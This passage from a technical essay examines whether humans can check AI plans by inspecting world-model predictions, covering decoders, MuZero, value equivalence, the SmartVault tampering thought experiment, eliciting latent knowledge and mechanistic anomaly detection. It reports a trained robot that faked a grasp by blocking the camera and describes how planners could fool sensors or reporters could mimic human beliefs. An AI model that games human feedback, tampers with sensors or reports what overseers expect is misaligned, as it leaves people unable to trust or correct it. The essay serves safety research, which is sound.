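| Real future images | GPT-4o | 52% |
| The current image and the planned actions as numbers | Fine-tuned Llama | 37% |

The gap between 82% and 35% doesn't show that text is a better medium than pictures, because the Llama model had trained on descriptions of these tasks and GPT-4o had not. GPT-4o got only 52% right with real photographs, so much of its error came from failing to recognise the grasp. Replacing the photographs with decoded predictions lowered its accuracy by another 17 points. A fairer test would fine-tune the same model on decoded images or ask people to judge them, but the study did neither.

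The kind of question also matters. In the toy kitchen, the same GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, correctly rejected 94% of the unsafe or failed plans by looking at ReOI's predicted frames. It had to notice whether the arm hit something or the pepper reached the pan, while in the FOREWARN test it had to say whether the fingers held the bag by its edge or its middle. Small decoded images may be good enough for judging collisions and whether the pepper reached the pan, but not for judging where the fingers grip a bag.

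The strongest result for text came when the researchers changed the instructions. They compared FOREWARN with a classifier that reads the predicted latent states and outputs only "success" or "failure". Under the original instructions, both achieved 80% success on the cup task. Then the researchers told the robot that the cup's handle was covered in oil, which made the previously good grasp a bad one. FOREWARN stayed at 80% and the classifier fell to zero. A description of what will happen remains useful when the standard for judging it changes because, unlike a verdict, it doesn't have the old standard built in.

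The language model was trained to turn predicted latent states into descriptions written by people who had watched the real outcomes. As with the decoder in *Mind the Gap*, this rewards it for correcting the world model's habitual mistakes. It may write "grasps the handle" because similar plans usually end that way, even if this particular prediction has the gripper missing the cup. The correction helps in familiar situations but may fail without notice in an unusual one. The training descriptions also concentrated on how the robot grips and handles the object, so they wouldn't teach the model to mention a glass of water tipping over at the edge of the scene. A reader could look for the glass in a picture, but can't look for it in a description that leaves it out.

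Fluent text hides missing information even better than a picture does. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Planner*, train a robot planner whose plan is a short sequence of vectors. To keep those vectors meaningful, a frozen language model has to reconstruct the written plan from them, one word at a time:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{m} \log P(r_m \mid \mathbf{z},\, r_{<m})$$

Here $r_m$ is the next word or piece of a word, $\mathbf{z}$ is the plan vectors, and $r_{<m}$ is all the text so far. The language model predicts each word partly from the words before it. After "align the gripper above the red", it needs little information from $\mathbf{z}$ to produce a plausible noun. A vague or damaged plan vector can therefore still yield a grammatical and sensible plan, without anything like the blur in a picture to reveal the problem.

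*X-Planner* suggests using the same language model to turn the hidden plan into text that people can inspect. The text would describe the robot's planned steps, not the consequences that a world model predicts, so a reviewer would still have to work out what those steps might cause. The paper's robot experiments used a different mode, in which the planner writes its steps in words from the start. The paper reports no test of whether the reconstructed text is faithful to the vectors. One such test would be to swap in the vectors from another task and see whether the text changes to match.

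## World models without decoders and models that keep only what predicts reward

A decoder fitted after training can show only what the latent states contain. In the block-pushing and two-room tasks, they contained most of the scene, so the decoded pictures were at least roughly right, but nothing guarantees this for other models. Many designers now train world models with no image loss. Some train them only to predict reward and related quantities, so the models can discard any information that doesn't affect the reward.

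### Why designers drop reconstruction

A robot's camera records wallpaper, shadows and people walking past as well as the mug. An image loss penalises errors in all of these, so the network uses some of its capacity on details irrelevant to the task. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) gives this waste as a reason for decoder-free models, world models trained without reconstructing observations.

Several experiments support the complaint. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) compares a decoder-free model with one trained on reconstruction, using the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that learn to move. The decoder-free model did as well against a plain background. When the background contained distractors or natural video, it did significantly better and was more efficient to train. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), planning on predicted latent states held up better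 than planning on predicted observations as plans got longer and observations got noisier. The model in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which doesn't use reconstruction, matched the reconstruction-based Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game.

The evidence is mixed on whether an image loss helps. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot policy trained on rollouts improved less when the researchers removed the image loss, but LeWorldModel planned better without one. The researchers guess that planning benefits from compact latent states, while learning a policy benefits from richer ones.

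### MuZero's three predictions

MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind, and the best-known system whose world model has no duty to describe the world. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on recorded games. The encoder turns the current board or screen into a latent state, and the dynamics model then follows the actions that were really played for five steps. At each step the network predicts three things, and training minimises their errors:

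$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k) \Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward term compares the predicted reward $r$ with the actual reward $u$. The value term compares the predicted value $v$ with $G$, which is the final result in a board game, or the sum of the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest in Atari video games. The policy term compares the network's predicted move probabilities, $p$, with $\pi$, the move probabilities from a full search. The last term only keeps the network's weights small.

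No term in MuZero's training loss compares a latent state with an image or with the encoding of the next image. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the latent states need not match the true state of the game, and that the agent can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero had been given the rules. It also set a record across 57 Atari games.

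### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model of this kind has to get right. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, a standard tool for evaluating a policy:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

Here $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The operator looks one step ahead under policy $\pi$, adds the reward for that step to the number for the next situation $s'$, discounted by $\gamma$, and averages over what might happen. A learned model has its own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses predicted rewards and predicted next situations. Let $\Pi$ be the policies and $\mathcal{V}$ the functions that the model has to handle. Given these two sets, the model counts as value equivalent to the real environment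 if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect these numbers. Adding policies and functions to the two sets rules out more models, until only a perfect one is left. This can take many functions. In a world with 100 situations and four actions, 39,600 free numbers describe how each action moves the agent between situations. If the model has to be right about ten functions under four suitably different policies, at most 36,000 of those numbers are still free, according to the paper's upper bound.

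A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), loosens the requirement so that the model only has to give each policy in $\Pi$ its correct long-run value, $\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi$. Even if $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, many different models can then qualify, and the best plan in any of them is also the best plan in reality. One such model, for a small maze of four rooms, moved the agent diagonally, which the real maze didn't allow. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value. A reviewer watching its rollouts would see impossible movements and reasonably conclude that the model was broken, although the plans based on it were optimal.

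Grimm and colleagues also show that a simplified version of MuZero's loss puts an upper limit on this kind of error, but only for the agent's current policy.

### The coffee robot and the vase

Suppose a robot earns one point when it delivers a cup of coffee to a desk, and nothing otherwise. A vase stands on a low table beside its route. In one plan the robot keeps its elbow tucked in, and in the other its elbow sticks out and knocks the vase to the floor. Both plans deliver the coffee on the fourth step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ both have a value of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The rewards, values and best next moves are the same at every step.

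MuZero's loss therefore stays the same if the network gives both futures identical latent states. The 2021 paper proves a general version of this result. The situation can be divided into $x$, the position of the robot and the coffee, and $y$, the condition of the vase. If values depend only on $x$ under every policy in $\Pi$, the model can assign any behaviour to $y$ and still be value equivalent. This condition fails if a policy in $\Pi$ reacts to the vase, for instance by stopping to sweep up the pieces, because the coffee then arrives late.

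A decoder is a function of the latent state. Given the same input twice, it produces the same picture twice, or draws from the same range of pictures if it is a generative decoder. Information theory states the general rule as the data-processing inequality:

$$I(W; \hat{O}) \le I(W; Z)$$

$W$ is a fact about the future, such as whether the vase breaks, $Z$ is the predicted latent state, and $\hat{O}$ is the picture decoded from it. $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Decoding can lose information about the world but can't add any. If the latent states are the same whether or not the vase breaks, $I(W; Z)$ is zero. If half of these plans break the vase, a reviewer who sees only the pictures will do no better than a coin toss at identifying which ones do. A larger decoder or more training might make the pictures look more plausible, but wouldn't help the reviewer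 identify those plans.

The theorem allows the model to discard the vase but doesn't require it to. Nothing in the training loss specifically favors removing the vase, and a large network may well keep plenty of detail it never uses. Keeping only some information about the vase could be more misleading than keeping none. The encoder might keep the vase in the current latent state while the dynamics model leaves it standing in every rollout, because predicting its fall wouldn't reduce the training loss. Decoding the current state would then show the vase in its place, and the reviewer would trust the display even though its predictions would never show the vase falling.

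The limit applies only to pictures made from the latent state alone. A separate video model could predict the crash from the current camera image and the planned actions. No theorem rules this out, because the video model doesn't rely on the latent state. But the picture would be another model's forecast and couldn't show what the agent's own model predicts. This hardly matters for the vase, because the reviewer wants to know what will happen to it. It matters more if the reviewer is trying to find out why the agent prefers one plan to another.

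### Joint-embedding models

LeWorldModel belongs to a different family that also has no image loss. A joint-embedding model predicts its own encoding of the next image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train it with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term of the training loss measures the gap between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real next frame. This gap would be zero if the encoder gave every image the same encoding, so the second term pushes the encodings to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. Training doesn't use reward, and the agent plans by choosing actions to reach the encoding of a goal image.

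Such a model never learns what earns points, so training doesn't particularly push it to leave the vase out of its encodings. But training doesn't reliably make it include the vase either, because spreading the encodings out makes them differ from one another without determining which features of the scene they record.

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) tests LeWorldModel on a task where the agent must push a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces around by itself. Distances between the model's latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with the white ball's position but only −0.0008 with the red ball's, and four-step plans succeeded 1.1% of the time. When the researchers added a small network during training that had to recover both balls' positions from the latent state, success rose to 92.4%. The failure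 doesn't occur on every task. On PushT, a block-pushing task, success was already 91.2% without the added network and rose to 95.2% with it.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that the latent states lacked the red ball's position, because it measures only the distances between them. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that a fact can be decoded accurately even if it barely affects the distance that the planner minimises. This is bad for the planner, but it helps a reviewer, because a broken vase that hardly changes the distance to the goal could still show up clearly in the decoded picture, where a person would object to it.

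*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models keep rich visual information but lose the physical consequences of actions, which are what a reviewer needs most. In Maes and colleagues' tests of surprise, LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when an object suddenly changed colour. A warning light turning red is more like the colour change, so a decoder may have less information about it than about a vase ending up on the floor, which is more like the teleporting object.

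### Looking inside MuZero

Two studies examined what MuZero's model had learned. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions with a decoder for five games and compared them with versions trained without one. The image loss trained the whole network, so the decoders helped shape the latent states. In the table, the scores for Go and Gomoku (five in a row) are Elo ratings, with the version without a decoder fixed at 1000. The scores for the other three games are average game scores.

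| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | What the decoded pictures showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9 by 9) | 1089 | 1000 | Accurate stones in short rollouts, blurred after 20 steps |
| Gomoku | 1049 | 1000 | Much the same, with some false, blurry stones |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | No ball |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4529 | 3733 | No moving object clearly visible |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | A blurry ball |

The decoder made little overall difference to playing strength. Even the 89-point gain at Go is weak evidence that it helped, because versions with other settings for the added losses scored from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend.

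The decoder probably left the ball out of its reconstructed Breakout images even though the agent was tracking it. An agent can't score 359 points at that game without tracking the ball, so its latent states almost certainly held the ball's position in some form. But the ball covers very few pixels, so omitting it added little to the decoder's reconstruction error.

Guei and colleagues also decoded the positions inside MuZero's search in Gomoku, and found that it had placed stones on occupied points and carried on after one side had won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. As with the diagonal moves in the maze, the search got good values from states that correspond to nothing real.

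He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, asked whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. They trained dozens of agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout, and compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones. The predictions were very accurate over short stretches but got worse over longer ones, even under the agent's own policy. They were worse still for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In general, the more a policy differed from the one that had gathered the training data, the less accurately the model predicted its value.

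MuZero still works because its search favours moves to which the policy network already gives high probability, and the model predicts these moves best. When the researchers removed that preference, MuZero failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. This is a problem for human review because a reviewer who dislikes the proposed plan will want to see what would happen if the robot did something else, and the model's predictions get less reliable as the alternative gets more unusual. The study measured rewards, which MuZero's model is trained directly to predict. Its predictions about what happens to a vase would be even less reliable, because it isn't trained to make them.

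Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. MuZero dates from 2019, and Guei and colleagues used small networks and only 16 to 18 simulated lines of play per move in training, compared with 800 for board games in the original MuZero. Their blurry pictures are weak evidence of what a large model built today would show. He and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to models trained with additional losses, as most later ones are. The underlying problem still occurs, however. In the 2026 study described earlier, when a planner using LeWorldModel could search freely for subgoals, it too found states where the predictions were poor.

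Newer work also suggests that a world model's legibility depends on how it is trained, not just on whether it is trained with a decoder. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) describes decoders fitted to several frozen models of robot scenes. Images decoded from LeWorldModel and a similar model showed parts of the robot and objects blurred or distorted, even with 24-layer decoders. A model built on normalizing flows, a type of generative network, preserved the gripper, mug and plate more accurately, although its decoder was also added after training.

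### Adding an image loss for the sake of inspection

An obvious remedy is to restore the image loss so that people have something to inspect. This barely reduced performance in Guei and colleagues' games, and it helped in the robot study from November 2026. But *DINO-WM* (2024) keeps the decoder's loss out of the dynamics model's training because including it made performance worse. The results from *Contrastive World Models* suggest that the image loss hurts performance more as scenes get more cluttered. Real homes and streets are cluttered, so the results from simple games may not carry over to the places where people would most want to review a robot's plans.

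The weight on the loss also needs some tuning. In Breakout, weights of 15 or less gave mostly wrong pictures, and weights of 25 or more gave much better ones. Very large weights could make training unstable, causing sudden spikes in the decoder's loss that damaged both the pictures and the play. A developer would have to find a workable weight for each new setting before training the agent that will act.

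Even a well-tuned image loss covers only what is visible in the recordings. If the robot never broke a vase during data collection, the loss won't penalize a model that predicts vases are unbreakable. The loss would make the encoder keep information about the vase, but the dynamics model would have no example of one breaking. An image loss also doesn't help with facts that no camera shows, such as a gas tap left slightly open.

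*TaskSense* (2026) compromises by keeping the decoder but reconstructing only what is relevant to the task. An attention mechanism filters the image before encoding and favours the regions that matter for control. This may well be good engineering, but it brings back the original problem, because the filter is designed to remove things like a vase that has nothing to do with delivering coffee.

A narrower fix, based on the theory of value equivalence, is to add to $\mathcal{V}$ a function that equals 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. A value-equivalent model that also predicts rewards correctly must then give the right probability that the vase will be broken after the next step. This doesn't require deciding how many cups of coffee a vase is worth, as putting the vase into the objective would. The extra network that Zhu and colleagues trained to recover the positions of the balls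 is similar, and they point out that it can be kept after training and applied to predicted latent states. But this fix requires someone to think of the vase in advance, and people wanted to look at whole pictures partly because they might notice something nobody had thought to list.

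## Camera tampering and the difference between predicted observations and predicted states

Even a perfect prediction of what the camera will record can mislead a reviewer, because some plans change what the camera records without achieving what the reviewer wants.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of agents' behaviour, asked which was better, and trained the agents to behave in ways people would prefer. One agent, a simulated robot, had to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that it instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The robot didn't need any notion of deceiving people, because training strengthened whatever they approved of, and from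 that angle a hand in front of the object looked like a grasp. The clips showed past behaviour, not predictions, but an accurate preview from the same camera would have fooled people in the same way.

### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this problem into a thought experiment. A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators for stopping thieves, and an AI system operates the actuators. The system's core is a predictor, a world model that takes the camera images so far and a candidate action sequence, and outputs the video the camera would record next. Most action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. Much as in ReQueST, their judgments train the objective, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted video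 scores well.

The search may find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor then correctly forecasts a video with a diamond in it. Three things that usually agree have come apart:

- The state: the diamond is gone.
- The observation: the camera shows a diamond.
- The belief: the person watching concludes that the diamond is safe.

A preview shows people the predicted observation, and an objective trained on their approval rewards what they believe about the diamond. Neither the observation nor the belief depends directly on the diamond's actual state, which is what its owner cares about. The planner's chance of finding a plan that tampers with the camera depends partly on how hard it searches.

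A better decoder would not help, since an accurate image of what the camera will see includes the fake diamond. Christiano and colleagues propose training a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They have good reason to think that the computation contains the answer, because the predictor has to take account of the picture in front of the lens to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has left with it. A value-equivalent model like MuZero's doesn't predict the video, so it doesn't have to take account of the picture.

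The problem of training an honest reporter is called "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The questions put to the reporter can be mundane, such as whether the diamond would still be there. A reviewer who learns that it would be gone can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

A small Bayes net shows why honesty is hard to train. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. This one has four variables: the plan ($A$), whether the diamond is in the vault ($D$), whether someone has tampered with the camera ($T$), and whether the video shows a diamond ($V$).

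$$A \to D, \qquad A \to T, \qquad D \to V \leftarrow T$$

Suppose a plan replaces the camera's signal in a way no person would notice. The video will then show a diamond if the diamond is there or if the tampering succeeds. The predictor gives the diamond a 1% chance of staying in the vault, but predicts that the video will almost certainly show one anyway.

The person watching can't follow the plan and has to rely on general expectations. Suppose they expect a theft in 10% of cases, and expect 1% of thieves to fake the video. After seeing a diamond on screen, they conclude:

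$$P_{\text{person}}(D \mid V) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 0.999$$

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's computation that corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault holds the diamond. The *human simulator* calculates what a person would conclude from only the plan and the predicted video. The direct translator gives the diamond a 1% chance of being in the vault, while the human simulator gives it 99.9%.

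Training can't easily separate the two, because people can only label situations they understand.

| Plan | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Leave the door open to a thief | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| Let a thief tape a photograph over the lens | Diamond, with the edge of the paper visible | Stolen | Stolen |
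| Replace the camera's signal undetectably | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

The first three plans can go into the training data with correct labels. Both reporters answer them correctly, so both have the same loss, and more examples like these would not change that. People would wrongly label the fourth plan "safe", so adding it would give the human simulator a lower loss than the other reporter.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent itself considers most probable. They replace the human judge with any evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all situations will copy the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes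 in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that copies it.

The second theorem assumes that the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that do equally well in training. Real training tends to find some solutions more readily than others, although nobody can yet reliably predict which ones. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but doesn't show how likely a dishonest reporter is. It also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and even with that advantage, correct feedback isn't enough to guarantee an honest reporter.

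### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by trying to describe a possible world in which it fails. They reject a remedy if they find even one such world, however improbable.

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't check. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, which gives the direct translator an advantage. But training could instead produce a better human simulator that checks all 100 weaknesses. It would do well on everything a human operator can devise and still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

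AI assistants could then teach people the missing physics. But training a network to predict how proteins fold, for example, may take far less computation than training one that can also explain each fold to a biologist. If explanation always takes more computation, the predictor will stay ahead of what people have learned, and the human simulator can imitate the best-informed people without reporting what only the predictor has found.

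A more speculative remedy is to search directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. However, the model that predicts best might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. People who adopted it could forecast the video very well but would no longer know how to answer the question.

### Penalties that favour the direct translator

If the training answers can't separate the reporters, a penalty on the way they work might. Training would then minimise

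$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \text{errors}(R) + \lambda\, C(R)$$

where $C(R)$ is some cost of the reporter $R$, such as its size. When both reporters make no errors, the cheaper one wins. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on size looks promising. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator needs 10 million parameters whatever the predictor is like, and the translator needs one parameter for every thousand in the predictor. The penalty then favours the translator only while the predictor has fewer than 10 billion parameters.

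The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Christiano founded, offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, gave 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each, and gave another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, as long as it survived the counterexamples already published. The organisers had a new counterexample for each of the main families of winning proposals.

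| What training would reward | Proposed in | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short computation | 2021 report | It can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | The training questions may be too easy for this to save much |
| Using only early steps of the predictor's computation | 2021 report | The simulator needs the finished video | The predictor may establish that nobody will notice a theft before it establishes whether one occurs |
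| Working with only one predictor | 2021 report | The simulator needs only a video, so it works with any predictor | A simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with all others |
| Consistent answers across similar situations | 2021 report | The simulator treats each situation separately | A more elaborate simulator can learn to pass the checks |
| Answers that help another AI reconstruct the predictor's state | Contest | True answers carry useful information | A reporter can encode the information in answers nobody can check, such as what is on the far side of the Moon |
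| Similar answers for similar internal states | Contest | The simulator's answer flips as soon as tampering becomes invisible | If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a small change that reverses the fact |
| Small updates to the reporter as the predictor grows | Contest | Keeping an honest reporter up to date may be easier than replacing it | The predictor may adopt a completely new way of predicting, which is easier to cover with a simulator |

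Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues were much more hopeful about penalising computation than about their earlier ideas, and left open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions could make it work. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledged that its counterexample depends on encoding information while keeping all the answers consistent, which may be computationally infeasible.

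Many of them also work only if translation takes a lot of computation compared with simulating a person. That might be true of an enormous predictor with alien concepts, but it is much less plausible for a world model as small as LeWorldModel. A tiny network can read an object's position from the model's latent state, but reproducing human reasoning about video takes a larger one. Experiments with reporters and probes can test how far this advantage extends.

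### More sensors

A simpler response is to install a second camera, or a scale under the pedestal. A view from the side would probably have exposed the robot hand. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how several versions of this idea could fail.

1. Keep some sensors out of the predictor's training, but show their readings to the people who label the data. A human simulator could infer that the sensors exist, predict their readings as well, and report what a person would conclude from all of them.

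2. Train a model to predict the reading of any sensor that someone describes, and ask it about sensors that nobody has built. All its training examples describe real sensors. If it can tell that a sensor doesn't exist, its prediction may be meaningless.

3. Have another AI design an experiment that would expose tampering after it has happened. The experiment might itself tamper with something and produce false evidence. One could count only short experiments as evidence, but thorough tampering may take longer to expose. Suppose tampering for $10N + 100$ steps creates a deception that takes $N$ steps to reveal. After 2,100 steps of tampering, revealing it takes 200 steps. An experimenter could fake a problem in an untouched vault in little more than 100, so the untouched vault would look more suspicious.

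4. Look for plans that closely resemble visible tampering. This fails if covert tampering is so delicate that any small change to the plan stops it from working at all.

The Alignment Research Center grants that the hopes behind these proposals may hold in practice, and it doesn't estimate how likely the failures are. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes a fairly strong case for sensors. It argues that in today's world, it would be bizarre for a human rebellion to succeed and leave no trace. Friendly AI systems could help design sensors and look for weaknesses. Reviewers could also reject any plan whose recorded actions and observations looked unnecessarily odd, without having to prove that tampering had occurred.

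The center still objects that the data from every sensor ends up in a computer, so a system that gained control of that computer could rewrite all the readings at once. It also objects that safety would depend on the defenders remaining physically stronger than AI systems that are searching for ways to fool them, and one mistaken assumption could end that advantage.

These objections have much less force for an arm that can reach only a tabletop. It can block a camera or push an object out of view, but it can't alter the data on a server. Even there, having several sensors can give a false sense of security. If three sensors each independently miss 1% of accidents, all three will miss only one accident in a million. That calculation may not hold for a planner that searches for good readings on all three, because it may find one plan that fools them all. Developers also have to record data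 from a new sensor and retrain the world model to predict its readings before a preview can include it. Until then, the sensor can reveal a bad plan only after the robot has carried it out.

### Whether the diamond appears for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid translation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes it in three steps. First, researchers collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything. Next, they find an explanation, $\pi$, of how the predictor's internal computation leads it to predict a diamond in those situations. Then, when the predictor also predicts a diamond for a new plan, they check whether $\pi$ still explains the prediction.

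The usual explanation for why each frame resembles the last might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video doesn't change, but the frames now match because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation depends on the atoms staying where they were because nothing disturbed them much, so it would fail even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom.

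More formally, let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the predictor expects a diamond on screen in situation $x$. For a new situation $x^*$, the method asks how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same causes that make $f$ vary in the training data. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Here an unusual input can pass if the predictor handles it in the normal way, and a familiar-looking one can raise the alarm.

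The method needs no labelled examples of tampering, which is an advantage because such labels are hard to trust. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) points out that the labels would have to come from a further measurement, such as a person's judgment, and that a technique should work even when that measurement can be fooled.

Plans that are new but harmless pose a serious difficulty. If the AI system defeats a new kind of drill with a new kind of lock, the diamond stays on camera for a reason that never occurred in the training data. An alarm that goes off for every new reason would block many of the inventive plans that make a planner useful. An alarm that allows new reasons needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones, which is close to the original problem.

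A second difficulty is that there may be no efficient way to tell apart two reasons for the same result. The center's example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number $n$ passes the test for a chosen smaller number $a$ if dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves the remainder $a$. Every prime passes, but so does $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, for every choice of $a$, because of a coincidence among its factors. The test therefore can't distinguish 561 from a prime. A predictor might similarly predict that the camera will show a diamond without determining which of two causes is responsible. No reporter could then extract the answer, because the predictor wouldn't contain it.

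Better tests for primes exist, and the Alignment Research Center knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms could not be distinguished efficiently. Still, it saw only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

Experiments have given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when one group of names appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule when another group appeared. Anomaly detectors learned the models' normal internal activity from easy questions with correct answers, and were then tested on whether they could detect the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

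The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a faulty case as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detectors that had also seen unlabelled test questions averaged between about 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the model. On questions other than arithmetic, every average for Llama 3.1 was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Detectors usually did better on an earlier version of the test that used only two names, probably because they were partly recognising the names. These detectors look for statistical outliers and don't use the kind of explanations the center wants, so their failures are only weak evidence against its proposal. The results do show that looking for unusual activity inside the network is not yet a dependable way to detect even simple quirks that researchers planted on purpose.

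### What training is likely to find

None of the counterexamples shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues chose to study the worst case because a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, perhaps with little warning. That justifies looking for a method with no counterexamples, but it isn't evidence that simpler methods will fail on a given robot. The Alignment Research Center expects the simple approach to work in small test worlds. In one example, a grid with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras and a robber, it sees very little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator.

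Some recent work tries to influence which reporter training produces. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each evaluator is. In use, the model is then asked for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Several entrants in the 2022 contest had suggested something similar. The organisers replied that the model might learn to imitate an evaluator that is somewhat better than any in training but still fallible. It might also behave unpredictably if asked to satisfy an evaluator that could never have existed.

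*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design in which the predictor has to state, in ordinary language, the hidden facts it relies on. Its training data distinguishes facts from people's statements of them, so that a question about the diamond isn't treated as a question about what a person would say. The design also penalises explanations whose stated probabilities contradict one another. The paper acknowledges that this solves only part of the problem, because it covers only what the model can put into words. The predictor might not be able to put into words what it understands about an unfamiliar way to tamper with a camera.

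### The research programme in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The problem is still open. Anthropic listed it in 2026 among the alignment tasks whose results are hard to check. Friedl and colleagues state the problem precisely but offer no solution.

The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile moved towards a more basic question: how to predict a network's behaviour from its weights without running it on samples. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, including kinds that never appear in testing, and to train the model to lower that estimate. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an early success, an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does, for most settings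 of the weights. The același paper lists anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and adds that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research, puts the effort at between one and ten full-time researchers.

Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he still hopes to use explanations of a network's behaviour to define better training objectives, but says the center has spent little time on this recently because the main obstacle is probably finding any explanations at all. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that the odds are less than even that finding them is practical for large networks. He gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses human researchers. If the approach fails, he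 thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

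## Reading specific consequences from latent states

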